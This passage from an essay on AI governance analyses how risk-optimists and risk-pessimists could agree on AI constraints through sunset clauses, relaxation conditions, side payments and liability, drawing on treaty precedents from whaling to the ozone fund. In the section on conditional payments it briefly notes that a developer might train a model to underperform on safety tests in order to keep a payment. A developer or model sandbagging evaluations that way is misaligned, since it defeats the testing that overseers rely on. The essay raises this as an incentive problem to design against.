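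### A constraint in two periods

In the running example, an immediate constraint costs the optimist 10 and gives it protection worth 2.5, a shortfall of 7.5. The constraint could instead be divided into two periods, each costing 5, and lapse after the first unless the trigger has fired. The optimist gives the trigger a 5% chance of firing, so its expected cost is 5 for the first period and 0.25 for the second, or 5.25 in total. If the trigger can fire only in the first period, and catastrophe can happen only after it fires, the lapse removes no protection and the shortfall drops to 2.75.

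The gap remains because the optimist pays for the first period whatever happens. It would break even only if the first period cost about 2.1 of the 10. Shortening the first period could lower its cost to that level, but would leave less time for evidence to appear.

The table compares this clause with three alternatives. The second row assumes that if the trigger has not fired, the pessimist is as likely to refuse to end the constraint as to agree.

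| Terms | Optimist's expected cost | Optimist's net result |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint stays for both periods | 10 | −7.5 |
| Constraint stays unless both sides agree to end it | 7.625 | −5.125 |
| Constraint lapses unless the trigger has fired | 5.25 | −2.75 |
| Constraint begins only if the trigger fires | 0.5 | +2 |

The optimist does best with a pure if-then obligation, but the pessimist has a reason to prefer the sunset clause. Suppose half the danger could arrive without setting off the trigger, and that this half is spread evenly over the two periods. The if-then obligation would be worth 25 to the pessimist and the sunset clause 37.5, because under the sunset clause the constraint would be in force during the first period.

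The optimist who gives a harmless trigger a 95% chance of firing gains little from a lapse that depends on the trigger, which reduces the optimist's shortfall only from 7.5 to 7.3. A plain expiry date would halve the shortfall to 3.75, because the optimist could refuse to renew whether or not the trigger had fired.

### When the parties disagree at the review

The two sides may still disagree at the review even if the trigger does not fire during the first period. That evidence favours the optimist's view by only about 2.4 to 1, so someone who began 90% confident in the pessimist's view would still be 79% confident. If the two sides do still disagree, the default determines the outcome.

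If the constraint lapses without a new agreement, the pessimist has to persuade the optimist to renew it. The burden is reversed if the constraint continues until both agree to end it. The side favored by the default also gains from delay. An optimist can prolong negotiations until a sunset date passes, while a pessimist protected by a continuing constraint can keep asking for one more study.

The clause in the example avoids a second negotiation by making renewal depend on the trigger. Requiring fresh consent is riskier for the pessimist, because an optimist who is still unconvinced after the trigger occurs can end the constraint without breaking the agreement.

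### Why states limit the length of agreements

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of 234 agreements that states concluded between 1925 and 2004, drawn from the United Nations Treaty Series. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) reports that more of them have a limited duration than an unlimited one. Koremenos's book *The Continent of International Law* puts the share with a limited duration at just over half for environmental agreements and more than 80% for economic ones.

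Koremenos argues that a limited term can make a promise more credible when the future is hard to predict, because a state is more likely to keep an agreement for a few years than to keep a permanent one that may become unfavorable. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos, 2005) supports this account with evidence that states in its sample chose limited terms more often when uncertainty was high and when they were more averse to risk, and less often when limited terms were more burdensome.

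The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 used national export quotas to raise and steady the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African producers were growing quickly and wanted room to expand. A limited term let both sides accept the first quotas. Later agreements changed the shares, and Brazil's fell from 39.2% in 1962 to 30.8% in 1983. The United States disliked managed markets but accepted this one for a time because it feared that collapsing coffee prices would ruin its Latin American neighbours during the Cold War.

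The coffee exporters could count each country's production when the term ended. Parties to an AI agreement may have much less evidence, since a few years without a catastrophe could reflect safety or luck. Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, modelled this difficulty. Uncertainty about who will gain makes states favour short agreements that they can renegotiate, but noise in the outcomes has the opposite effect because it makes learning from experience harder.

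The data also provide only limited evidence about optimists and pessimists. Koremenos classed 60% of the sampled agreements as highly uncertain, meaning that events could change the gains from cooperating. This classification does not show whether the parties held opposing estimates of a danger. Uncertainty is also not the only influence on the terms states choose. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that existing institutions have a significant effect too.

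### Conditions for relaxing a limit on AI

Finke asks how an agreement between the NATO countries and China could relax a cap on training compute. A *relaxation condition* is a stated condition for loosening a limit. Finke looked for precedents in arms control treaties, the Paris climate agreement and the ozone agreements. None specifies what would count as success and end the whole treaty. Most of their exit terms cover states that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

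Some of these treaties have end dates. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. The two countries extended it in February 2021, two days before it would have ended. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has since expired.

Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing the limit by four criteria: accuracy, verifiability, how much sovereignty they leave to each state, and whether they have worked in earlier treaties. An accurate condition relaxes the limit only when the danger has fallen, even if companies try hard to meet the condition without reducing the danger. A verifiable condition leaves no doubt about whether the parties have met it. The table gives Finke's ratings on the first three criteria.

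| Condition for relaxing or leaving | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| No AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |
| A condition that the parties specify later | Not rated | Not rated | High |

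Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. That order assumes that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Finke expects states that fear it less to give more weight to the other three criteria. Signatories who disagree about the risk would therefore partly disagree about the choice of condition too. An optimist would lean towards a fixed date, which has good precedents and is easy to verify, while a pessimist would want evidence of progress in safety.

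A fixed end date has other weaknesses. Companies that expect the cap to end can spend the time preparing to expand, and they know exactly when to lobby against renewal. Better algorithms would also weaken the cap before it expired.

Progress in safety is a better guide to the danger but harder to turn into a rule. Finke describes a safeguard against misuse that was tested for about 3,000 hours without anyone finding a way to get harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developer opened the testing to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A relaxation condition based only on the first test would have loosened the limit too soon.

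Finke's recommendation would put off the choice by keeping a cap in force for five years while the parties gather evidence. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap that deal with rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the states could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the cap for two more years or end it. This is still a sunset clause, and if every state had to consent to an extension, one optimistic state could end the cap after five years by refusing both the conditions and the extension. As a variation, Finke suggests that agreement among a chosen group of signatories could be enough to move to the next phase.

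Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the halt would continue by default until developers could build superintelligence safely, which the draft says could take decades. Finke quotes three of its conditions for ending the halt: an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious global AI project under international monitoring. Only a few governments would have to approve changes, beginning with an executive council of the United States and China. Even so, optimists who think alignment is nearly solved would have to wait for pessimists to agree, and might reasonably treat the halt as permanent.

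### Commercial whaling since 1982

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. Its *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* set all commercial catch limits at zero for that season "and thereafter". The commission was to assess the effects on whale stocks and consider other limits by 1990 at the latest. This review clause left the suspension in place by default, because it required the commission to consider other limits but not to adopt them.

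Many supporters of the commercial whaling moratorium had presented it as temporary. Britain told the International Whaling Commission in 1981 that it had in mind "a moratorium and not a permanent ban", and Spain called it a temporary interruption in 1982. Morishita (2013) collects these assurances in *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium* to argue that the commission later betrayed them. Morishita, a Japanese fisheries researcher, defends whaling, but the quotations come from the commission's records.

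For the promised review, the commission's scientists spent more than eight years developing a cautious method for setting safe catches, and unanimously recommended it. When the commission failed to adopt it in 1993, the British chair of the scientific committee, Philip Hammond, resigned, asking why the committee existed if its unanimous advice was "treated with such contempt". The commission accepted the method the following year but required an inspection scheme before anyone could use it.

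Negotiations over that scheme lasted more than a decade. The IWC's *The 'moratorium'* describes disputes over observers, DNA records, costs and animal welfare. Morishita accuses whaling opponents of adding a new condition whenever the whalers accepted an old one. Inspections were a reasonable demand, since a safe quota doesn't protect whales if whalers exceed it, but the moratorium stayed in place as long as any detail was unresolved.

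The voting rule reinforced this default. The moratorium had passed by 25 votes to 7, one more than the required three-quarters majority. Lifting it also required three-quarters, so slightly more than a quarter of the voting members could keep it in place. In 2005, a Japanese proposal that would have lifted it received 23 votes for and 29 against, when it needed 39 in favor. Five years later, the commission's leaders proposed a ten-year compromise that would have kept the moratorium in the rules while allowing a smaller number of catches under the commission's control, but this also failed.

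Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019. When announcing the decision, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs complained that the commission had never properly considered changing the moratorium, despite its duty to do so by 1990 (*Agriculture, Fisheries and Forest*, 2018). Japan stopped whaling in the Antarctic and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. It told the commission's scientists that it would calculate its catches by their method, which was the result of the review (Japan, 2020). Japan had waited more than 30 years for the review to change the rules, and it applied the result only after leaving.

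The moratorium on commercial whaling still stands. At a meeting in Hobart in October 2026, supporters of whaling proposed a resolution with a path towards resuming it, but the resolution was no longer under consideration by the last day, as Mongabay's *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026) reports.

An optimist could conclude from this history that a review is of little use when the other side can block any change. In the two-period example, suppose the optimist sees only a one-in-ten chance that the pessimist would release it from the constraint after a quiet first period. The optimist's expected cost is then 9.5, nearly as much as under a permanent constraint.

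However, the whaling dispute was also about ethics. Some members thought whaling wrong however many whales there were, so no whale count could answer their objection. Britain's assurance in 1981 had required satisfactory killing methods as well as safe numbers. By the time Japan announced its withdrawal, Defra's *Japan's decision to leave the IWC* (2018) stated that Britain wanted a commission without commercial whaling. The whaling countries had also lost a vote on the moratorium, rather than accepting it in exchange for a review. An AI optimist negotiating a treaty could insist on better terms before signing.

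### Radioactive waste at sea

In 1983 the parties to the London Convention, which regulates dumping at sea, adopted a voluntary moratorium on dumping radioactive waste until independent experts had reviewed its safety. Two years later the experts found no scientific or technical grounds for treating sea disposal differently from the alternatives, according to a history by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency.

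That finding appeared to favour the countries that wanted to resume dumping, but the panel also identified scientific gaps that researchers would have to fill before anyone could assess the consequences precisely. The International Maritime Organization's *Dumping of Radioactive Wastes at Sea*, the 1985 resolution that followed, noted both findings. According to ICSF, an organisation that supports fishing communities, the parties then extended the moratorium until further studies were complete. The original moratorium had been due to last only until the experts reported, so the extension changed the condition for ending it from an expert review to a fuller set of studies.

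By the early 1990s the parties were considering more than whether dumping was safe. Their 1993 resolution, in the London Convention records, cites a precautionary approach and a call from the 1992 Earth Summit to finish studies on replacing the moratorium with a ban. The Los Angeles Times' *37 Nations Vote to Ban Dumping of Nuclear Waste in Oceans* reports that 37 countries voted for a binding ban in November 1993. Each member had 100 days to opt out, and the ban included its own review, a study due within 25 years.

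Britain abstained, but The Independent pointed out that opting out of the new ban would have made Britain, France and Belgium unpopular for no immediate benefit, because another agreement already barred them from sea dumping for 15 years.

In both cases, the review produced findings that the optimists could use, but the constraint stayed. A pessimist may see this as a success, because the constraint held while important questions were still open. An optimist has a reason to demand a real expiry date next time, or a rule specifying in advance which findings would loosen the constraint. Neither case shows how long a temporary limit on AI would last. Whaling and sea dumping mattered to a few countries and small industries, whereas a limit on AI would hold back some of the world's most valuable companies, which could press much harder for its removal.

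### Dates in AI laws and bills

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires regular reviews but continues unchanged by default. By January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. The department can only recommend changes, so the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP stays in place unless the legislature amends it. This default does not clearly favour pessimists, because as algorithms improve, dangerous models may need less computation than the threshold, and anyone who wants the law to cover them would have to persuade the legislature to lower it.

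The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to take part in a federal testing programme. Its sunset clause would end the programme after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Seven years is a long time in AI, so a party that is optimistic about AI risk would bear most of the burden it worries about before the first renewal vote. A pessimistic party that expects the greatest danger in the 2030s would have to win that vote just as the programme became most important.

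Optimists have also asked for temporary restraint from the other side. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on the enforcement of many state AI laws. Two senators negotiated a five-year version, but the compromise collapsed and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Its length was not the only issue, since many opponents objected to overriding the states at all. A time limit reassures a party only if the constraint ends before the harm that party fears. A pessimist who expects dangerous AI within five years would gain nothing from a promise that states could regulate it again in ten.

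## Compensating risk-optimists for accepting constraints

A time limit reduces what an optimist expects to lose under a constraint, but often not by enough to secure its agreement. In the two-period example, the optimist was still 2.75 short even though the constraint would lapse unless the trigger fired. A pessimist can cover such a shortfall with a side payment. The optimist does not have to change its mind or expect future evidence to change it. Payment can therefore secure agreement even from an optimist who expects the trigger to fire and sees no danger in it. Neither an if-then obligation nor a sunset clause would satisfy that optimist.

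### The range of acceptable payments

In the running example, any payment between 7.5 and 50 leaves both sides better off by their own estimates. With a payment of 20, the optimist gains 12.5 and the pessimist gains 30.

The lowest payment an optimist will accept depends much more on the cost of the constraint than on its risk estimate. The constraint costs 10, and an optimist who puts the risk at 1% values the protection at 2.5, so it needs 7.5. One who puts the risk at 0.12% needs 9.7, and one who sees no risk needs 10. The pessimist can therefore skip most of the argument about risk, but it still has to judge the constraint's real cost, which the optimist has a strong incentive to exaggerate.

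A deal is possible whenever the two sides together value the protection at more than the constraint costs. In the example, the constraint costs 10 and each side values the protection at 250 times its own risk estimate, so their estimates must total more than 4%. Two parties that both put the risk at 3% could also make a deal. Each would value the protection at 7.5, so the constrained side would need at least 2.5 in compensation, and the other would pay up to 7.5. But if the constraint cost 60, no payment could satisfy both the original optimist and the pessimist, because together they value the protection at only 52.5.

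A flat payment also encourages false claims, since a party that privately puts the risk at 10% would accept the constraint without payment but can get paid by claiming to be an optimist.

### Paying only if the trigger has not fired

The pessimist can lower its expected payment by promising to pay on the review date only if the trigger has not fired by then. The optimist thinks it has a 95% chance of collecting, so a promise of about 7.9 is worth 7.5 to it. The pessimist sees only a 40% chance of having to pay, so it expects to pay about 3.2.

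| When the pessimist pays | Amount that satisfies the optimist | Cost the pessimist expects |
|---|---|---|
| At signing | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| At the review, if the trigger has not fired | 7.9 | 3.2 |
| At the review, if the trigger has fired | 150 | 90 |

The saving of 4.3 comes entirely from their disagreement, like the extra gains from the athlete's title bonus. In the last row, the same disagreement makes the opposite promise far too expensive, because the pessimist values the protection at only 50. The conditional payment also makes posing as an optimist less profitable, because a party that privately believes the trigger has an even chance of firing would expect to receive only about 4.

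However, the optimist loses its payment when the trigger fires, which is when the pessimist most needs it to comply. An optimist persuaded by the trigger would have its own reason to comply, but an unpersuaded one would get no compensation for a burden it considers pointless. The pessimist could promise to pay whether or not the trigger fires, but that would be the flat payment again, at the full price. The cheaper design therefore suits an optimist who would accept the evidence, or one whom the agreement can force to comply.

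It also gives the optimist a reason to hide evidence. A developer that runs its own tests would lose 7.9 by reporting that the trigger had fired, and it could train a model to do badly on the tests. If inspectors caught half of all concealment, a fine of about 7.9 would remove the expected profit. If they caught only one case in five, the fine would have to be about 32. The pessimist has the opposite incentive. It saves 7.9 if the trigger fires, so it might press the testers to count a borderline result. Neither side should therefore choose the testers on its own.

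If the review date arrives without an alarm, the pessimist has already had the protection and gains nothing more by paying for it. In *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages*, Harstad (2013) describes villagers in the Solomon Islands who agreed with the Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, to protect bottlenose dolphins in return for 2.4 million Solomon Islands dollars. After receiving little of the money, the villagers killed as many as 900 dolphins.

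An AI developer that was not paid could retaliate by resuming the work it had suspended. To prevent this, the pessimist could deposit the 7.9 at signing with a neutral bank, which would release it on the review date unless independent testers reported that the trigger had fired. The pessimist would then tie up the full 7.9, although it expects to pay only 3.2.

### What a pessimist could offer

Money is the simplest payment, but states and companies may want other things more. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) examine three kinds of benefit: resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and a share of the profits. A state could make any of these conditional on joining a safety agreement. The researchers warn that sharing resources or access can make misuse easier and bring more competitors to the frontier, and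 that the harm could outweigh the benefits.

| Offer | Possible form | How it could raise the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Cash, or a share of AI profits | The recipient can spend it on chips |
| Computing capacity | Chips, or time on a monitored cloud | The recipient can train dangerous models |
| Access to models | Use through a controlled interface, or a copy of the weights | More people can misuse the model, and a lagging developer can catch up |
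| Shared benefits | Medical and farming tools, licences, a joint laboratory | Low for narrow tools, higher for general methods |
| Relaxed export controls | Permission to buy advanced chips | A rival becomes stronger at the frontier |
| Security guarantees | A promise not to exploit a lead in AI | Low while all sides trust the promise, high if it collapses |

Sharing AI profits could compensate parties for restraint without any transfer of technology. Under the Windfall Clause, a proposal that Dennis and colleagues discuss, companies would promise to give away part of their profits above a very high threshold, such as a substantial fraction of world economic output. A company gives up little by signing before it has such profits, but the temptation to break the promise grows with the sum owed. OpenAI capped its investors' returns and planned to pass the excess to a nonprofit, but removed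 the cap when it restructured in 2025.

Rivals could also promise each other a share of the winnings. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) suggests that such agreements could make collective action problems less severe. In the racing game described earlier, a side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with nothing, while mutual restraint gives each side 3. If each side had promised to hand over 1.5 after winning alone, the winner would keep only 2.5, so it would prefer mutual restraint. But a side that expected its rival to race would still race, because racing would bring it 2 and holding back only 1.5. The promise therefore helps only if each side also trusts the other to hold back.

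Computing capacity is valuable to almost any AI developer, so it is safer to lend it than to give it away. A cloud provider can check what its customers are doing and cut off anyone who trains a prohibited model, whereas a state that has shipped chips abroad may be unable to recover them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, offers reluctant states access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with economic sanctions as a possible alternative.

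A developer can monitor and withdraw access to a model through a controlled interface, but it cannot recall weights that others have copied. The power to withdraw access protects the pessimist, but Dennis and colleagues warn that it also leaves the recipient dependent. If a country runs its public services on a foreign model, the provider can later demand unrelated concessions by threatening to switch it off. An optimistic government that foresees this will ask for more compensation or insist on a copy of the weights.

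Some benefits avoid most of these problems. AI tools for health care or agriculture, for example, have fewer dangerous uses than a general-purpose model. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an international safety project that would publish its safety findings for everyone but could license its commercially valuable inventions cheaply to member states. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* that current development could shut billions of people out of AI's benefits. Many governments may therefore want such an offer even if they aren't worried about catastrophe, but it would not be worth much to a state that already leads in AI.

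Market access is worth more to leading states. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal under which an international body would certify countries that enforce its AI standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. This would reward countries that join and penalize those that stay out. It would not spread dangerous technology to new places, but it would have little effect unless the largest markets took part.

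Relaxed export controls could appeal to a state that cannot buy the best chips, such as China. The United States would spend no money, but it would give up part of its lead and help a rival train stronger models. Dennis and colleagues also point out that a leading state could introduce new controls just to have something to trade away. A safer bargain would relax controls only on chips inside monitored data centres.

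Some of the optimist's compensation can come from customers instead of the pessimist. The AI Futures Project suggests a rule requiring companies to devote, for example, 70% of their computing capacity to serving outside customers and 25% to published safety research. Companies would have little capacity left for building stronger models but could still earn revenue from existing ones. If those sales recovered 6 of the 10 that the constraint costs the optimist, the lowest acceptable side payment would drop from 7.5 to 1.5.

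### Fur seals and the ozone layer

In 1872 Henry Wood Elliott, an artist and naturalist, estimated that about four million fur seals lived on Alaska's Pribilof Islands. Hunters at sea then devastated the herd. NOAA's *North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911* explains that when hunters shot a female, her unborn pup and the pup she was nursing on land died too. An arbitration tribunal imposed rules on the hunters in the 1890s, but according to *The Bering Sea Fur Seal Arbitration*, the rules failed and hunting at sea increased.

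In 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Great Britain, which acted for Canada, agreed to ban sealing at sea. The countries that owned the breeding islands would keep hunting on land and share the skins. Under the *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals*, the United States and Russia each gave 15% of their skins to Canada and 15% to Japan. Japan, which owned a smaller herd, gave 10% of its skins to each of the other three. The United States also paid Britain and Japan $200,000 each at the start, which it would recover by keeping some of the skins it later owed them.

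The treaty's negotiators foresaw that the country that owned a herd could avoid sharing the catch by killing no seals. If the United States stopped the hunt, it owed Britain and Japan $10,000 each per year, which it could later recover with 4% interest. It owed nothing while the herd was below 100,000. Russia and Japan promised to take at least 5% of their herds each year, within limits, during the last ten years of the treaty's initial term.

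In 1912 Congress banned the hunt for five years, and the herd recovered. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the Second World War. It succeeded partly because the larger herd supplied more skins, which compensated everyone for their restraint. The parties also refused to import skins without an official certificate, which made it harder to profit from cheating. A pause in AI development would not yield a growing harvest to share, so most of the money for compensation would have to come from elsewhere.

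The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. China and India initially stayed out, because they would have had to pay for substitutes to solve a problem that richer countries had largely caused. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund to cover developing countries' agreed extra costs. The fund had $160 million for its first three years, with another $80 million available if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

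The fund has since received more than $4 billion. By 2010, developing countries had phased out nearly all their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known of these chemicals. Scientists later detected new emissions of one CFC, much of it from eastern China, so monitoring was still necessary despite the payments. The fund's rules also gave developing countries a reason to limit their use of the controlled chemicals, because a country could lose its favourable terms if it used more than 0.3 kilograms per person.

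The fund paid for the switch to substitutes that did nearly the same job. An AI agreement could likewise pay for security upgrades, testing or safer training methods, whose costs accountants can estimate. The cost of giving up a more capable model would be much harder to calculate, because it has no substitute.

### Forests in Guyana and oil in Ecuador

In 2009 Norway offered Guyana up to $250 million over about five years to keep its rate of deforestation low. According to Harstad, Norway would pay $5 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and the parties counted 100 tonnes per hectare, so Guyana earned $500 for each hectare of forest loss below a baseline. The parties partly negotiated that baseline, which was well above Guyana's past rate of loss.

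Norway paid most of the money. In 2019, Anand Roopsind, Brent Sohngen and Jodi Brandt estimated that Guyana had lost 35% less tree cover from 2010 to 2015 than it would have without the agreement. This kept about 12.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere. At the full $250 million, each tonne would have cost nearly $20, four times the price in the formula, because the high baseline meant that Guyana was also paid for keeping trees it would not have cut down. Tree cover loss rose again after the payments ended.

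This problem would be harder to solve in an AI agreement. Satellites can measure how much forest is left, and past losses give some idea of what would have happened without the payments, but nobody can observe the models that a company would have built. A company that had already decided to delay its next model for commercial reasons could be paid for doing nothing new.

Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, proposed a larger bargain in 2007. Ecuador would leave about 850 million barrels of oil beneath Yasuní National Park, in the Amazon, if other countries paid $3.6 billion, half of the revenue it expected from the oil. Correa cancelled the offer in 2013, when only about $13 million had arrived. Drilling began in 2016. In 2023 about 59% of Ecuadorian voters chose to end it, without the compensation Correa had sought.

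Germany, which had shown early interest, declined to pay into the fund. Its development minister, Dirk Niebel, feared that other countries with oil would ask for similar payments. Many governments would have benefited from leaving the oil in the ground, but none had to pay, and each could negotiate how much it would contribute. The Multilateral Fund avoided this problem by assigning each rich country a share of the budget.

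### Rewarding the threat to race

Niebel's worry also applies to AI. If pessimists pay whoever threatens to build something dangerous, more parties will make the threat, and those already making it will try to look more dangerous. Harstad's model describes this incentive and explains why the payer may delay too long.

In the model, an owner can profit by destroying something that a payer wants to preserve, such as a forest. In each period, the payer decides whether to buy the forest, and if it doesn't, the owner decides whether to destroy it. The payer has no reason to buy while it expects the owner to leave the forest standing, but the owner will leave it standing only if it expects the payer to buy soon. If the owner were certain to destroy an unsold forest, the payer would buy at once, so the owner would rather wait for the payment.

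Neither side's behaviour can therefore be fully predictable. In the equilibrium that Harstad considers most plausible, each side acts in any period with just enough probability to leave the other indifferent between acting and waiting. The table applies the model to the AI example, where the optimist gains 7.5 by going ahead, the pessimist loses 50 if the optimist does, and both value a gain in the next period at 95% of the same gain now.

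| Price of restraint | Chance per period that the pessimist pays | Chance per period that the optimist goes ahead if unpaid | Chance that the payment comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8% | 1.2% | 94% |
| 20 | 3.2% | 3.2% | 50% |
| 30 | 1.8% | 7.0% | 20% |

All three prices would leave both sides better off, but the deal usually fails at the highest one. A high price makes the pessimist more inclined to wait and the optimist more willing to hold out for it. Ecuador's request for half of its expected revenue may have had a similar effect.

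The result depends on the payer's freedom to wait. A pessimist can avoid the problem by committing in advance to pay a fixed, fairly low price to any party that meets stated conditions. The pessimist also has less reason to wait if the optimist is visibly about to start a dangerous training run.

Harstad also finds that the owner gains by making destruction more profitable, because the payer is then more likely to buy, but gains nothing by making the forest more valuable to the payer. An optimistic AI developer hoping for an offer might likewise build extra data centres to make its threat more convincing. An agreement can weaken this incentive by basing payments on capacity that existed before negotiations began and covering documented costs instead of the profits the developer says it could have made. These rules are less generous to a newcomer with honest plans to expand, who may then stay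 out of the agreement.

In the model, a payer usually has to rent restraint abroad, because protecting a distant forest itself would be expensive. A pessimistic state cannot buy a rival's AI industry, so it would also have to rent restraint. Each time a lease expires, the two sides return to waiting for each other. Longer leases reduce this problem, but an optimist who wants an early sunset date will resist them.

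### Several payers and one optimist

If five pessimists each value the protection at 50, any one of them could afford to pay the optimist 7.5. But each would rather another paid, since all five would get the same protection. Adding payers can therefore make matters worse. In a version of Harstad's model with several identical payers and a price of 20, the owner goes ahead at a rate 30% higher with two payers than with one, and 54% higher with ten.

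Fixed shares are one remedy, and conditional pledges are another. Each of the five governments could promise to pay 1.5 if all the others did the same. A government that refused would save 1.5 but lose protection worth 50, so none would have a reason to refuse if the condition were believable. But the other four might drop the condition and cover the missing 1.5 themselves, and a government that expected this could still refuse. Payers also have to honour their pledges. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the United Nations' target for foreign aid in 2023. A recipient would therefore have good reason to ask for a deposit.

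### Payments between rivals

A pessimistic government might accept this reasoning and still refuse to pay its main competitor, because voters would see the payment but not the catastrophe it helped to prevent. Dennis and colleagues expect states to share least when AI matters most to their power, which is also when a pessimist would most want to buy restraint.

Rivals have nonetheless paid or helped each other when they saw a clear benefit to themselves. Under a 1993 agreement, the United States bought reactor fuel that Russia had made from 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, much of it from dismantled nuclear weapons. Russia was poor and on fairly good terms with Washington at the time, so this is weak evidence about the United States and China today. Dennis and colleagues give a more modest example involving China, which receives American data on objects in space to prevent satellite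 collisions. States could also pay into a common fund, so that no government has to pay its rival directly.

If one AI company paid another to keep a product off the market, competition authorities could treat the payment as an illegal agreement between rivals. American courts have allowed antitrust challenges to drug makers that paid competitors to delay cheaper versions of their medicines. A government could avoid this problem by taxing some AI development and subsidising restraint. The AI Futures Project lists taxes and subsidies among the possible ways to slow frontier AI development.

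### Whether strategic advantage has a price

Some states may see AI as a route to lasting military and economic dominance. No plausible sum of money would compensate such a state for giving up a lead, and it might doubt that any promise would still protect it once its rival became stronger. A security guarantee addresses that fear directly, but it has to still hold after a large change in the balance of power.

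The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* tries to make a guarantee credible by letting the United States and China each destroy the other's AI computing capacity. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic objects that each government would put its economy at the mercy of its greatest rival, with no agreed procedure for settling disputes before either used that power. One of the scenario's authors replied that even a loosely structured deal would be better than the present situation. The objection is still serious for an optimist, who would be accepting a definite new danger to prevent one it thinks unlikely.

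A rival's own restraint may be the most valuable thing it can offer. Suppose a state gains 200 if it wins the race and loses 200 if it doesn't. If it thinks it has an even chance of winning, it expects to gain nothing from racing, so it gives up nothing if both sides stop. If it puts its chance at 60%, it expects to gain 40. It values the protection at 2.5, so, ignoring the other costs of the constraint, it would want at least 37.5 on top of mutual restraint, which the pessimist could pay. At 75%, the expected gain is 100, and the pessimist could not pay enough.

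A close race is therefore the best time to make an offer. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months in AI capabilities and that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. *AI 2040* predicts that the side falling behind will want a deal more than the leader does. The critic doubts that China will see itself as falling behind, since it leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and many other technologies.

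A side payment lets a risk-optimist and a risk-pessimist cooperate without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, but the price still depends on who they think will win the AI race. If two governments each gave themselves a 75% chance of winning, at least one would be wrong, but both would still demand more than the other could pay.

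## Liability, insurance and bonds

A side payment goes to the optimist before anyone knows who is right about the danger. Under liability, the optimist pays, and only if harm occurs. This is a financial if-then obligation triggered by the harm itself, so a developer that thinks harm is unlikely should expect to pay little. In the running example, full liability for the other side's loss of 500 would have an expected cost to the optimist of 5 by its own estimate and 100 by the pessimist's. The optimist would prefer this to the immediate constraint, which leaves it 7.5 worse off.

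### Three ways to price a belief

In an ordinary negligence case, the victim has to show that the developer failed to take some reasonable precaution. Under *strict liability*, the developer pays for the harm even if it was careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples of activities subject to strict liability. He wants the law to treat the development of some AI systems in the same way. Negligence is hard to prove when nobody knows how to make a system safe, and courts judge it narrowly. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil points out that a court asks whether a driver was speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians. A court would be just as unlikely to ask whether a developer should have built its system at all.

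Strict liability makes a developer bear other people's losses, but it does not change the developer's beliefs. In the example, halving the risk saves the optimist 2.5 in its own expected losses and 2.5 in expected damages, which is still less than the 10 that the constraint costs. A sincere optimist would therefore accept the liability and not adopt the constraint. Liability lowers the risk estimate at which the constraint breaks even only from 4% to 2%.

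*Compulsory insurance* makes a developer's costs depend on the insurer's risk estimate. A developer must buy a policy that covers harm to others before it may train or release a model. Suppose the insurer puts the chance of catastrophe at 6% and charges its expected loss. The premium is 30, or 15 if the developer adopts the constraint. The optimist still puts the risk at 1%, but adopting the constraint now costs it 10 and saves it 15 in premiums. Weil gave a similar answer when the interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked whether liability could influence companies that do not believe in the danger. Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, so Weil expects them to be more cautious than such a developer.

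A *forfeitable bond* is money that a developer deposits in advance and loses if a specified harm occurs. Victims can collect it even if the developer goes bankrupt. At 4% interest, locking up 500 for a year costs 20, however likely the developer thinks the harm is. The table compares the three arrangements for a developer that does not adopt the constraint.

| Arrangement | Cost if the developer puts the risk at 1% | Cost if the developer puts the risk at 20% |
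|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for 500 | 5 | 100 |
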